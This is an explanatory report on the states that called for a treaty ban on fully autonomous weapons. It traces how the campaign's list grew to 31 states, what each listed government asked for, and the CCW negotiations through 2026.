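# The states calling for a treaty ban on fully autonomous weapons

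## The list of states and how it grew

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control. A person may switch it on, but sensors and software then determine what it strikes, where and when. A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition as long as a human operator picks each target. Campaigners call these weapons "killer robots", and diplomats call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems". States have never agreed how much human judgement over an attack counts as "meaningful", so it is unclear exactly which weapons fit the definition, and much of the diplomacy since 2013 has been spent arguing about this.

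In 2013 Human Rights Watch and several other non-governmental groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, to seek a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. By August 2021 the coalition had more than 180 member organisations in 67 countries, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). Over those eight years the campaign and Human Rights Watch kept a list of the states that had publicly called for a ban. Pakistan was the first state on the list, and the final total was 31.

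The worries behind these calls were partly legal and partly moral. The legal worries were about whether a machine can tell a civilian from a soldier and who is responsible when it gets this wrong. Many governments also objected on moral grounds to any machine deciding who dies. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), a survey of 97 countries' positions, records that Russia and the United States replied that a new treaty was "premature". Early supporters mostly had future weapons in mind, but Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) gives Ukraine as an example of a battlefield where armies now deploy such weapons.

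Most of the talks have taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties in 2026. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols. One of these pre-emptively banned blinding lasers, so supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite it. In 2013 the parties told their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, and the talks began the following year (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). A Group of Governmental Experts has led them since 2017 (Bruun, 2021, *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*). Despite the group's name, any party to the convention can take part.

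CCW parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that all the others want. Under Article 8 of the convention, as Stop Killer Robots points out, a majority of the parties can have a conference convened to negotiate a new protocol. In ordinary meetings, though, the length of the list had no formal weight, because 31 states could not outvote one. The list was a tool of persuasion, and the people who kept the count were also the ones using it to persuade, which matters when reading it.

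### How a state got on the list

The campaign read governments' statements at multilateral meetings, judged which ones amounted to a call for a ban, and recorded the date of each state's first such call. It published the results in short documents that it reissued periodically. The March 2016 edition, Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2016), lists 66 states that had spoken about the weapons in a multilateral forum, nine of which had called for a ban.

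The campaign did not count every statement about autonomous weapons as a call for a ban. Of the 30 states with a dated call, 21 had spoken about the weapons on an earlier occasion without being listed. Austria, for instance, first spoke in May 2013 but did not join the list until April 2018. The other nine, including Pakistan, called for a ban the first time they spoke on the subject.

Supporting a ban at home was apparently not enough to put a country on the list. Belgium's parliament endorsed a ban on the use of these weapons in July 2018, and in December 2019 Canada's prime minister instructed his foreign minister to advance international efforts to ban them. Human Rights Watch reported both actions but did not list either country. In September 2020 a new Belgian government went further and declared that it was "aiming for an international ban". Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional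 Weapons Policy Brief* (2020) quotes this line approvingly, but Belgium was still not on the list a year later.

Group statements did not put a state on the list either. In a March 2018 paper, the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly African, Asian and Latin American states outside the major military alliances, asked for a treaty with "prohibitions and regulations". If the campaign had attributed that position to every member, the list would have grown from 22 states to about 125. Instead, the campaign noted the paper below the list and invited "national statements affirming support" (Stop Killer Robots, *Country Views on Killer Robots*, 2018).

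Some entries were close calls. China is on the list with an asterisk because it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production. Colombia is listed for a statement that Human Rights Watch describes as a call for a treaty to retain meaningful human control. The organisation reasoned that banning fully autonomous weapons means prohibiting weapons that lack such control, so the two demands are equivalent. That seems reasonable, but it makes Sri Lanka's absence hard to explain. Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) documents that Sri Lanka argued for both prohibitions and a legally binding instrument at the CCW meeting of September 2020. Someone else reading the same speeches could probably have counted a few more or fewer than 31 states.

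### From one state to 31

The table gives each group of additions, with the meeting under way at the time.

| Date of call | States added | Meeting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2013 | Pakistan | UN Human Rights Council | 1 |
| 13–16 May 2014 | Ecuador, Egypt, Holy See, Cuba | CCW informal experts | 5 |
| 16–17 April 2015 | Ghana, Bolivia | CCW informal experts | 7 |
| 12–13 November 2015 | Zimbabwe, State of Palestine | CCW annual meeting | 9 |
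| 11–14 April 2016 | Algeria, Costa Rica, Mexico, Chile, Nicaragua | CCW informal experts | 14 |
| 12–13 December 2016 | Panama, Peru, Argentina, Venezuela, Guatemala | CCW Review Conference | 19 |
| 13–17 November 2017 | Brazil, Iraq, Uganda | CCW Group of Governmental Experts | 22 |
| 9–13 April 2018 | Austria, China, Djibouti, Colombia | CCW Group of Governmental Experts | 26 |
| 22 November 2018 | El Salvador, Morocco | CCW annual meeting | 28 |
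| 21 August 2019 | Jordan | CCW Group of Governmental Experts | 29 |
| 24 October 2019 | Namibia | UN General Assembly, First Committee | 30 |
| Between November 2020 and August 2021 | Kazakhstan | Not known | 31 |

Of the 30 dated calls, 28 fall on days when CCW parties were meeting. The exceptions are Pakistan, which spoke at the Human Rights Council before the CCW had taken up the subject, and Namibia. This pattern is partly due to the campaign's method, since it looked for statements at multilateral meetings and governments made most of them at the CCW. The dates show when a delegate read out a position, which the government may have settled on months earlier. Still, the pattern suggests that the Geneva talks gave governments a reason to decide on a position.

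Growth was fastest between April 2016 and April 2018, when the list went from nine states to 26. The next five additions took more than three years. The ban states' share of everyone who had spoken tells a similar story. It was 9 of 66 in March 2016 and 26 of 85 in April 2018, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2018), or from about one in seven to a little under one in three. In August 2020 it was 30 of 97, which is practically the same share as two years before. (The tally of speakers has small errors, so these fractions are approximate. Uganda was missing from it for two years after calling for a ban, and when the campaign finally put Uganda in, Namibia fell out.)

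The pandemic may explain some of the slowdown, since it disrupted the schedule of meetings in Geneva from early 2020, and states had always joined the list at meetings. It can't explain all of it, because delegates from 56 parties took part in the September 2020 session, some of them online, and the campaign's count was still 30 that November. A simpler explanation is that the governments most open to a ban had already asked for one.

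Kazakhstan is the only state whose call for a ban has no date. It had discussed the subject since 2015, and at the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2019 its delegate raised concerns about the weapons and asked for more work to understand them, according to United Nations coverage of the debate. The campaign counted 30 states in November 2020. On 2 August 2021 Human Rights Watch named 31, including Kazakhstan, without explaining why it was included. The call most likely came in a written commentary that Kazakhstan submitted to the expert group that spring, though this is a guess based on the timing. The commentary appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), an archive run by a disarmament programme that follows the talks. In November 2025 the Government of Kazakhstan's *Regional Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems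 was Discussed in Astana* restated the country's support for a pre-emptive ban.

No state ever came off the list. Every name in the 2016 edition reappears in the editions of 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020 and in the final list of August 2021. This is limited evidence of continued support, because a state did not have to repeat its call for a ban to stay on the list. Bolivia's entry rested on one statement from April 2015, its only comment on the subject up to August 2020. According to Human Rights Watch, China had not explicitly repeated its call for a ban treaty since April 2018. The list shows which states had ever called for a ban, and a state that had since lost interest would still appear on it.

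The campaign was less consistent in listing its opponents. In November 2018 it named twelve states that did not support negotiating a treaty. By October 2019, Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2019) named eight, leaving out Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden. But the list's description had also changed, to states that had expressed "firm opposition", so the positions of those four may not have changed much.

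### Who the 31 were

Fifteen of the 31 states are Latin American: Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Mexico, Nicaragua, Panama, Peru and Venezuela. Eight are African (Algeria, Djibouti, Egypt, Ghana, Morocco, Namibia, Uganda and Zimbabwe) and six are Asian or Middle Eastern (China, Iraq, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and the State of Palestine). The only European states are Austria and the Holy See. Nine of the Latin American states joined in 2016, and the only other state to join that year was Algeria.

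The list contains no member of NATO. Human Rights Watch named China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as investing heavily in autonomous weapons. Of these six, only China is on the list, and the ban it called for would still let it keep developing and producing them. Apart from China, the states asking for a ban had little to give up. Two of them, the Holy See and Palestine, are observers at the United Nations and have no vote in the General Assembly.

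Twenty-two of the 31 states are full members of the Non-Aligned Movement: all eight African states, ten of the Latin American states, and Iraq, Jordan, Pakistan and Palestine. Seven more are observers (Argentina, Brazil, China, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Mexico). Only Austria and the Holy See have neither status. But the 22 are fewer than one in five of the movement's members, and the rest never made a national call that the campaign counted.

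The states on the list were not a group in the diplomatic sense, though campaigners sometimes wrote as if they were. Human Rights Watch (2019), for example, complained that Japan had "yet to join the group of 29 countries" calling for a prohibition. Stop Killer Robots (2020) reported that 37 states raised the subject in their own statements at the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2020, and that the only joint statements by states came from the European Union, the Non-Aligned Movement and the Nordic countries.

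The Geneva records for 2021 are more useful, because by then the list was complete and delegations were forming blocs to draft text together. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) includes several blocs, none of which matches the list. Brazil, Chile and Mexico, all listed, usually spoke together. A "Group of 10" combined seven listed states (Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Palestine, Panama and Peru) with three unlisted ones (the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay). Austria, Brazil, Chile and Mexico also wrote joint papers with three other unlisted states, Ireland, Luxembourg and New Zealand. Pakistan and Cuba, two of the earliest names on the list, mostly spoke for themselves. Listed states seem to have chosen partners by region and by the text under discussion, and a past call for a ban was neither necessary nor sufficient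 for working together.

### The monitor and its count of 130

By late 2020 the campaign wanted regulation as well as a ban. In a policy brief that November, it asked states to prohibit systems that target people and systems that nobody can meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. By then the list's title had also changed to refer to a treaty to "ban and restrict" killer robots. A count of states that wanted a ban therefore no longer measured support for the treaty the campaign was proposing.

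In 2021 the campaign created a monitoring and research team, Automated Decision Research, and launched it publicly in 2022. The team tracks state support for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, meaning any treaty or protocol that binds the states that join it. In April 2025 it counted 129 states in favour, 12 opposed and 54 undecided, according to *The Political Landscape* (2025), a guide to national positions. The number in favour was 130 in August 2026 and on 4 September, when the team's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) described it as the number of states that had expressed "general support" since the monitoring began.

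The counts for 2013 (one state), 2021 (31) and 2026 (130) do not all measure the same position, so the rise from 31 to 130 does not mean that the movement quadrupled in five years. The 31 states wanted these weapons made illegal, though China wanted only their use banned. The 130 supported binding rules of some kind, which is much easier for a state to agree to. A legally binding instrument can prohibit some weapons and restrict others, so a state that wants only restrictions can back one without wanting to ban anything.

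The wider group also existed while the narrower list was still growing. In the same November 2020 brief that counted 30 states for a ban, Stop Killer Robots reported that more than 65 CCW parties had endorsed group statements calling for a treaty to prohibit and restrict the weapons. Nine months later, Human Rights Watch wrote that most of the nearly 100 countries with a public position had repeatedly called for a new treaty, "including 31" that wanted a ban. Much of the gap between 31 and 130 therefore predates the monitor, and it is little evidence of how many governments came to support a ban after 2021. The monitor's own count has recently changed by only one state in well over a year.

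The 130 states that support a legal instrument make up two-thirds of states worldwide, but support was lower among the countries that spoke most at the expert group's March 2026 session. Automated Decision Research looked at the 26 that spoke most and found that 13 supported an instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

The team now keeps a third count, of states willing to open negotiations on the text that the expert group has drafted. There were 76 in September 2026, but some of them are not among the 130 because they have not yet explicitly supported a legal instrument.

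Nobody appears to have updated the narrower count since August 2021. The campaign's briefing of August 2026 cites the 130 countries and the "over 70" ready to negotiate, and Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) gives the figure as 76. The number of states that would call for an outright ban today is therefore unknown. It could well be more than 31, because many governments have spoken since, but finding out would require reviewing five years of speeches and making the same judgement calls the campaign made for the first eight years.

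## What the listed states asked for

The campaign's list gives only a name and a date for each call for a ban, but the governments on it did not all ask for the same thing. They differed over which weapons and which activities to prohibit. A treaty can forbid armies to use a weapon but still let them develop, buy or sell it.

### Pakistan, Algeria and Austria

On 30 May 2013 the Human Rights Council debated a report by Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who wanted countries to adopt national moratoriums on the weapons. Pakistan, the first state on the list, went further. Its delegate, Mariam Aftab, said that the international community should "consider a complete ban", according to The Express Tribune's *UN human rights expert demands freeze on robot weapons*. That wording is rather tentative, but *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous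 robotics'*, an account of the debate by the British disarmament group Article 36, reports a firmer request from Pakistan for a pre-emptive treaty like the one on blinding lasers.

Aftab cited drones as her reason, saying experience had shown that nobody could stop such weapons once they were in use. *Norm-making and the Global South* (Bode 2019) names the drone strikes on Pakistani territory as one reason the country took up the subject so early, when most developing countries still thought of it as science fiction.

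By 2024 Pakistan's position was much more specific. That year the UN Secretary-General asked governments for their views, and Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) covers 58 replies from states and groups of states. Pakistan wanted to prohibit unpredictable and unexplainable systems that decide to use force without human control. For other autonomous weapons it proposed limits on how long, over what area and on what scale they operate, and on how many times they attack. It was also setting aside money for military AI. Hoppenbrouwers (2024), in *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls*, attributes this to rivalry with India, arguing that Pakistan supports legal limits but would rather match India's weapons if no limits are coming.

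Algeria made one of the broadest calls. In April 2016 it asked for a treaty prohibiting the "acquisition, design, development, testing, deployment and transfer and use" of lethal autonomous weapons systems, according to Human Rights Watch. Egypt and Venezuela listed similar activities. Algeria was worried about an arms race and about armed groups acquiring the weapons, and by 2019 it wanted meaningful human control at the centre of the treaty talks. The Arab Group, to which Algeria belongs, asked in September 2020 for a treaty with both prohibitions and restrictions. Algeria had not sent the Secretary-General its own reply by August 2024.

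Austria's call on 9 April 2018 covered only autonomous weapons that are not under meaningful human control. Its foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, repeated the demand at the General Assembly in 2019, saying that "we cannot allow machines to decide over human life and death". In its 2024 reply, Austria proposed to prohibit systems whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control, and systems that target people in ways that violate human dignity. It would regulate the rest. It also wanted the treaty to draw on human rights law and criminal law, since police forces and others are likely to use such weapons outside armed conflict.

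### China's ban on use

On 13 April 2018, the last day of the same Geneva meeting, China said it wanted to negotiate a CCW protocol prohibiting the use of fully autonomous weapons. Wareham (2018), who coordinated the campaign, writes in *Report on Activities* that the campaign questioned the Chinese delegation, which replied that it did not want to ban development or production. The campaign added China to the list and noted this in a footnote.

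The footnote leaves out the definition, which limits the ban much further. China had told the same meeting that lethal autonomous weapons have five characteristics, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* noted at the time. *China's position on autonomous weapons* describes a weapon that carries a large enough charge to kill, and says no human intervenes or has control at any stage of the task. Nobody can stop the weapon once it is activated. It kills and maims regardless of conditions or targets, and it learns on its own from its environment.

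If a weapon has to meet all five conditions, hardly anything qualifies. A drone that picks its own targets falls outside the definition if it has a working off switch, or if its software can tell a tank from a bus. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, and few commanders would want a weapon they could not recall. Hoppenbrouwers concludes that the definition excludes the systems armies are likely to use, and that it lets China side rhetorically with smaller developing countries without moving towards an effective treaty.

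China's choice to limit the ban to use is easier to defend, because it is closer than Algeria's position to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. That protocol, which Pakistan, Egypt, Chile and several other listed states cite as their model, prohibits using and transferring the lasers but not developing or producing them.

China's written positions have changed. Lawfare, a national security website, noted in April 2018 that a Chinese paper from December 2016 had supported a binding protocol, while the paper China released days before its call for a ban did not. China (2022) proposed that the talks focus on weapons platforms with "a lethal mission payload". In 2024 it wanted to divide lethal autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which a legal instrument would cover. It also warned that general prohibitions could weaken countries'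 legitimate defences. China's *Working paper* (2025) does not call for a ban but supports further talks in Geneva and decisions by consensus.

### The borderline entries

Bolivia is on the list because of a single statement. At a CCW meeting in April 2015, it called for a ban, arguing that governments should not hand the right to life over to machines. It did not attend another CCW meeting on the subject through 2019. Human Rights Watch cites the campaign's own report of the meeting as its source for the statement.

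Colombia is listed on the inference that a treaty to retain meaningful human control amounts to a ban. Four days before Colombia spoke, Human Rights Watch (2018) told the meeting that the campaign saw the two as "two sides of the same coin", as long as the control is "truly meaningful".

A government can accept a duty of human control and then read it loosely. The Netherlands considered it enough for people to control a weapon while programming it, before deployment, without also controlling how it selected and attacked targets. A treaty based on that view would require "human control" and still permit weapons that the campaign wanted to ban. Colombia's position left less room for this reading, because it had said in 2015 that human control should persist "at all times".

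By contrast, Belgium and Canada talked about a ban but did not ask for a treaty. Judging by its title, the July 2018 resolution in Belgium's parliament was about stopping Belgium's own armed forces from deploying killer robots and armed drones. Belgian officials told a CCW meeting in November 2019 that a prohibition needed international support, but they did not explicitly propose new law. Canada's prime minister gave his instruction in a letter to his own minister, but Canadian diplomats did not go on to support treaty negotiations. In 2024 Canada still had not declared support for a treaty, and said it was unclear what gaps in the law one would fill. Belgium had not sent its own reply by August 2024, though the European Union's reply supported prohibiting some systems and regulating others.

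Germany's foreign minister called for a ban in September 2018, but the campaign did not list Germany, whose officials had not supported opening negotiations.

Most of these decisions fit the rule that a government had to ask, in its own name and at an international meeting, for new law prohibiting weapons without meaningful human control. Bolivia and Colombia meet this rule, while Belgium, Canada and Germany do not. South Africa does not meet it either, because it wanted a treaty to "regulate" the weapons, and neither does Kazakhstan's statement of November 2017, which asked for a binding measure to prohibit *or* regulate them.

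The campaign did not apply this rule evenly, though. It left out four states that had also asked for binding rules or a new treaty. In March 2019 Luxembourg asked for a legally binding instrument with an obligation to maintain human control, which is close to what Colombia had asked for. Sri Lanka proposed a binding framework that October with meaningful human control as its "central thrust". Liechtenstein wanted binding standards to keep a human in the decision. Zambia said in 2016 that "a ban must be on the table" and called for a new treaty the following year. Luxembourg's absence is the most interesting, because it would have been the only NATO member on the list. The campaign may have asked these governments what they meant, as it did with China, and received answers that ruled them out, but if so it did not publish the answers.

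### Why group statements did not count

In March 2018, the Non-Aligned Movement asked for "prohibitions and regulations", a phrase that does not specify which weapons should be prohibited and which regulated. The African Group's statement on 9 April was stronger, and was a clearer call for a ban than Colombia's. The group recommended concluding a treaty "at the earliest" and said that weapons "not under human control should be banned". Bode also quotes the group's description of handing control to machines as "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant, and against public conscience".

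Benin delivered the African statement but was never added to the list. Human Rights Watch counts it among 20 CCW parties that had attended meetings on the subject without giving their own views. The four states the campaign added that week (Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti) had all made national statements.

This caution was justified because the Non-Aligned Movement includes India, which opposes a treaty. Counting every member would have put one of the main opponents on the list. A Philippine diplomat told Hoppenbrouwers that the movement had not been very active in the expert group because its members disagreed. Harvard's *A Compilation of Materials Apparently Reflective of States' Views* (Lewis, 2020) is similarly careful, noting only that a member's views "may be reflected" in a group's statements.

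Requiring a national statement also had a drawback. *Strained missions*, a study based on interviews with diplomats, describes how small states in the Global South struggle to find the time and expertise for these talks. A mission with a handful of staff may only be able to join a group statement, so a state that makes no statement of its own is not necessarily indifferent. After the African statement, Djibouti, Morocco and Namibia were the only African states to join the list.

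In March 2020, Stop Killer Robots listed 30 countries as calling for a ban, but the same document loosely said that the Non-Aligned Movement "and its 125 member states" had continued to call for one.

### From one ban to two tiers

The debate moved closer to the movement's phrase than to the campaign's list. Under what diplomats call the two-tier approach, a treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. In May 2018 the campaign already counted states that wanted new law of some kind separately, and it listed 32 of them, compared with 26 that wanted a ban.

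A single ban would cover a weapon only if it counts as fully autonomous. For example, an operator might be able to supervise an armed drone but in practice leave it circling over a town for six hours. The manufacturer could argue that a human is in control, and if that argument succeeded, the ban would not apply. A second tier of rules would still limit how long the drone may fly, where it may fly, and what it may attack. Human Rights Watch similarly argued for regulating systems that are not inherently unacceptable but that people can use without meaningful control.

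Human Rights Watch reviewed the statements from the CCW meeting of September 2020 and found that listed states were already proposing rules for autonomous weapons. Cuba suggested a sliding scale, with stricter rules for weapons with greater autonomy and lethality. Argentina wanted restrictions on self-learning weapons. Chile proposed prohibiting weapons that humans cannot control and weapons that make life-or-death decisions. At least 30 of the 46 states that spoke used the term "human control", and at least 13 objected to using autonomous weapons against people.

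In their 2024 replies, at least nine of the listed states supported some combination of prohibition and regulation: Austria, Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Cuba, Egypt, Mexico, Pakistan and Peru. Bolivia and Colombia had not replied individually by August 2024, but both belong to the Ibero-American group, which submitted a joint text supporting a treaty with "prohibitions and regulations". Five of the nine divided the weapons as follows.

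| State | Would prohibit | Would regulate |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Systems that people cannot adequately explain, predict or control; targeting people in ways that violate their dignity | All other autonomous weapons, to ensure meaningful human control |
| China | "Unacceptable" lethal systems | "Acceptable" lethal systems |
| Cuba | Making, possessing and using fully autonomous weapons; any unpredictable system | Semi-autonomous weapons, including drones |
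| Egypt | Weapons that can operate without any meaningful human control | Other military uses of AI |
| Pakistan | Unpredictable, unexplainable systems that use force without human control | Duration, area, scale and number of attacks |

For Cuba and Egypt, the first tier is essentially the old ban, with regulation added, so they gave up nothing by changing the format. This is less clear for China, whose first tier could ban almost nothing.

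The two-tier format also attracted governments that had rejected a ban. France was one of five states that explicitly opposed negotiating new law in April 2018. Six years later it supported a two-tier instrument and said that states must prohibit systems operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The change is smaller than it appears because the word "completely" narrows the prohibition, as it does in the Chinese definition. Governments can agree on two tiers and still disagree about which actual weapons belong in the first. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, interviewed diplomats from every UN regional group and found that their positions were more nuanced than a choice between negotiating a treaty and not negotiating one, but that governments rarely express these nuances in the debate itself.

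### How much the listed states would give up

A country that was never going to build the weapons arguably gives up little by calling for a ban. China, the listed state with the most to lose, asked for the narrowest ban. Hoppenbrouwers finds that a developing country's security situation predicts its position better than its membership of the Global South does. Brazil and Mexico, far from the likely battlefields, are critical of the weapons, while states near conflicts tend to be more accepting because they want to acquire them. He expects more governments to become more accepting as their rivals arm.

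Having no fully autonomous weapons to give up can't explain why some states joined the list, because most of the states that stayed off it had none either. Canada said that it had "no plans to ever acquire" them, and Spain said much the same. Botswana and Mali objected to the weapons but did not call for a ban. Egypt, Iraq, Pakistan and Palestine, which are all in or near conflicts, did call for one.

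The objection also assumes that only the owners of a weapon have a stake in it. Ghana answered this in 2015, when it said that the weapons' proponents "believe they will not be the victims, but that others will". Countries that expect to be attacked with these weapons have a strong interest in a ban, even if they have none to give up.

The states calling for a treaty ban may not be able to get one. Bode argues that researchers have too often assumed that Western states make international norms and developing countries accept them. Small states can make up for a lack of power by using international forums and working with campaign groups, as small Western states did in the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. On autonomous weapons, she argues, developing countries are doing the same and taking the lead.

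Bode's evidence is better on participation than on influence. She observed two of the Geneva meetings, interviewed two experts and counted formal contributions. The number of ban supporters contributing rose from five in 2014 to 18 in 2018, but much of that rise reflects the list's growth from five members in 2014 to 28 by the end of 2018. She wrote that nobody yet knew whether the effort would succeed.

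The precedents support her case only partly. The blinding-laser protocol shows that CCW parties can prohibit a weapon before armies start using it, and the 1997 landmine treaty shows that determined states can finish a treaty outside the CCW. But lasers and mines are objects that a treaty can name fairly easily, while autonomy, as Ireland pointed out in its 2024 reply, is a feature of how a weapon functions and not a type of weapon. Mines also had a long record of victims by 1997, whereas Blanchard and Goussac suggest that early warnings about autonomous weapons may have met with so little urgency because of a lack of public outrage.

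The closest parallel may be the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. By Bode's count, 98 of the 122 states that voted for it were from the Global South, and they adopted it against the wishes of all the major powers. No nuclear-armed state has joined. A ban on autonomous weapons adopted this way could stigmatise them and would bind its members, but the armies most likely to use them could stay outside it. Mexico was open to that risk as early as April 2016, when it called for a ban and said the negotiations "should not necessarily be done through CCW".

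## Three attempts to open treaty negotiations in Geneva

Mexico had reason to doubt that the CCW could produce a ban, since the leading military powers belong to it and each of them can block a decision. Supporters of a treaty still asked the other parties for a mandate to negotiate one, in 2018, 2021 and 2026. A mandate is the short passage in a meeting's final report that sets the expert group's next task, and the parties often argued mainly over its verb. The verb mattered because a group told to "consider" a subject can finish its work without drafting any rules, while a group told to "negotiate a protocol" fails if it doesn't produce one.

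### August 2018

In the last week of August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the expert group start negotiating a legally binding instrument. It would require people to keep meaningful control over a weapon's "critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets. All three countries had called for a ban, but their proposal set out a duty to keep human control. It could attract more support than a ban because more governments wanted new law of some kind.

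Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States spoke against negotiating, mostly arguing that it was too early and that existing law was enough. France and Germany preferred a political declaration, which would have had no legal force. The parties agreed only to more discussion, and the group's meeting time fell from ten days in 2018 to seven in 2019. Those talks produced eleven non-binding guiding principles.

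### The Sixth Review Conference, December 2021

CCW parties hold a Review Conference about every five years, and the expert group was supposed to send recommendations to the one that opened on 13 December 2021. Digital Watch records that the group's members had made proposals ranging from a treaty to no new legal measures. They could not agree on any conclusions.

Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) describes what followed. The Non-Aligned Movement, speaking for more than 100 states, cited an "urgent need" for a legally binding instrument. Austria asked for "urgent negotiations on prohibitions", a blunter request than its 2018 proposal. The Holy See, New Zealand and South Africa also wanted to start negotiations, though New Zealand and South Africa were not on the campaign's list. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a binding protocol.

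The conference told the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", which could mean a handbook as easily as a treaty. Thirteen states that wanted a treaty complained jointly about the unfinished work, and Palestine, one of them, added that delay put national interests above those of humanity. Switzerland and 15 other states said that governments should invoke consensus to protect their own positions "responsibly and seldom". But none of these states blocked the mandate, presumably because the alternative was no mandate.

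### The case against a treaty

According to Human Rights Watch (2021), India, Russia and the United States argued at the expert group's autumn 2021 session that international humanitarian law, the body of rules on how wars are fought, was already sufficient. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage. On this view, using an autonomous weapon that can't meet those requirements is already illegal, so a treaty would add nothing.

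Treaty supporters replied that the drafters of the existing rules had assumed a person would apply them. Recognising that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender can depend on body language and local culture, and whether an attack is proportionate can change with small changes in the facts. Supporters also said that governments disagree about what the existing rules require of autonomous weapons. Ecuador said that a binding instrument was the best way to settle this, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned that some countries might develop and use weapons that others consider unlawful. States had earlier adopted a protocol on blinding lasers despite disagreeing about whether existing law allowed them.

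The second reply is stronger because two armies can read the same rule differently however good their software is. The first depends partly on what machines can perceive and judge, which changes as the technology improves.

Russia, India and the United States also argued, in July 2022, that autonomous weapons can reduce civilian casualties. Russia added that machines do not "panic" as people do. Cuba replied that the human tendency to panic may be a good thing, and Panama said that the meeting was not the place to promote arms. Neither reply really answers the claim about casualties, which could well be true of some weapons in some settings, such as a ship's defences against incoming missiles. A better answer is that a two-tier treaty would let armies keep the systems they can control, so the claim is not an argument against one. Italy made roughly this point at the same meeting, saying that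 combining prohibitions and regulations would preserve human control without holding back technology.

The argument that a treaty is premature has weakened the most, because armies have started to use the weapons. It still has some force, since even activists say deployments so far are limited to select cases, according to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report.

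A CCW protocol binds only the states that choose to join it, so the opponents could have let the others negotiate and then stayed out. They objected even to negotiations, which suggests they were also worried about the pressure a treaty would put on states that did not join.

In 2021, Portugal suggested a non-binding compilation of existing law as a way round the dispute. It said this would not rule out a treaty, but several opponents of a treaty took up the idea as a substitute, and the Philippines called it a "distraction". China did not take a clear position that year on whether existing law was adequate.

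### The draft elements

In November 2023 the parties gave the expert group a more specific mandate, to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). Elements are draft provisions that negotiators could later turn into treaty articles, but the mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, spent three years revising a single "rolling text".

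By December 2025 the group had provisionally agreed on a definition of the weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This is much broader than China's five-part definition because it can include a weapon with a working off switch. However, the group had agreed that no part of the text would be final until all of it was.

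The text had gaps that mattered to the listed states. Seven of them had asked in 2021, as members of the Group of 10, for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots complained that the expert group had not addressed these weapons. The campaign also worried that the talks now focused more on compliance with existing law and less on meaningful human control.

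Even so, in September 2025 Brazil read out a joint statement for 42 countries calling the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations". Of the states on the campaign's list, Reaching Critical Will records Pakistan, Palestine, Panama and Peru among the signatories, but not Morocco, Nicaragua, Uganda or Venezuela. The signatories also include at least seven NATO members (Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden), though the campaign's list never included any. In 2018 Spain and Sweden had not supported negotiating a treaty.

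Automated Decision Research counted 46 states ready to negotiate on the text by the end of 2025. It added 26 in March 2026 and four in September, for a total of 76. Also in September, Brazil read an updated statement for 47 countries, and the African Group, which had backed a legally binding instrument in March, called the text "a sufficient foundation for negotiations". Automated Decision Research's count is less strict than the old list because it includes states that spoke only through a group.

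The 76 had endorsed versions of the text dating from May 2025 to 31 August 2026, the first day of the group's final session. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia pushed to delete or dilute widely supported provisions during that session. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, made a similar accusation, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, its chair later told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference (United Nations transcript, 2026). The opponents had therefore accepted a set of elements for the first time, but it was weaker than the one the 76 had endorsed.

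### The Seventh Review Conference, November 2026

The expert group's mandate was due to expire at the end of 2026, and governments had different ideas about what should replace it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Under their proposal, negotiators would build on the elements agreed in September. The proposal did not specify any prohibitions. Belgium, like Spain and Sweden, had been reluctant in 2018.

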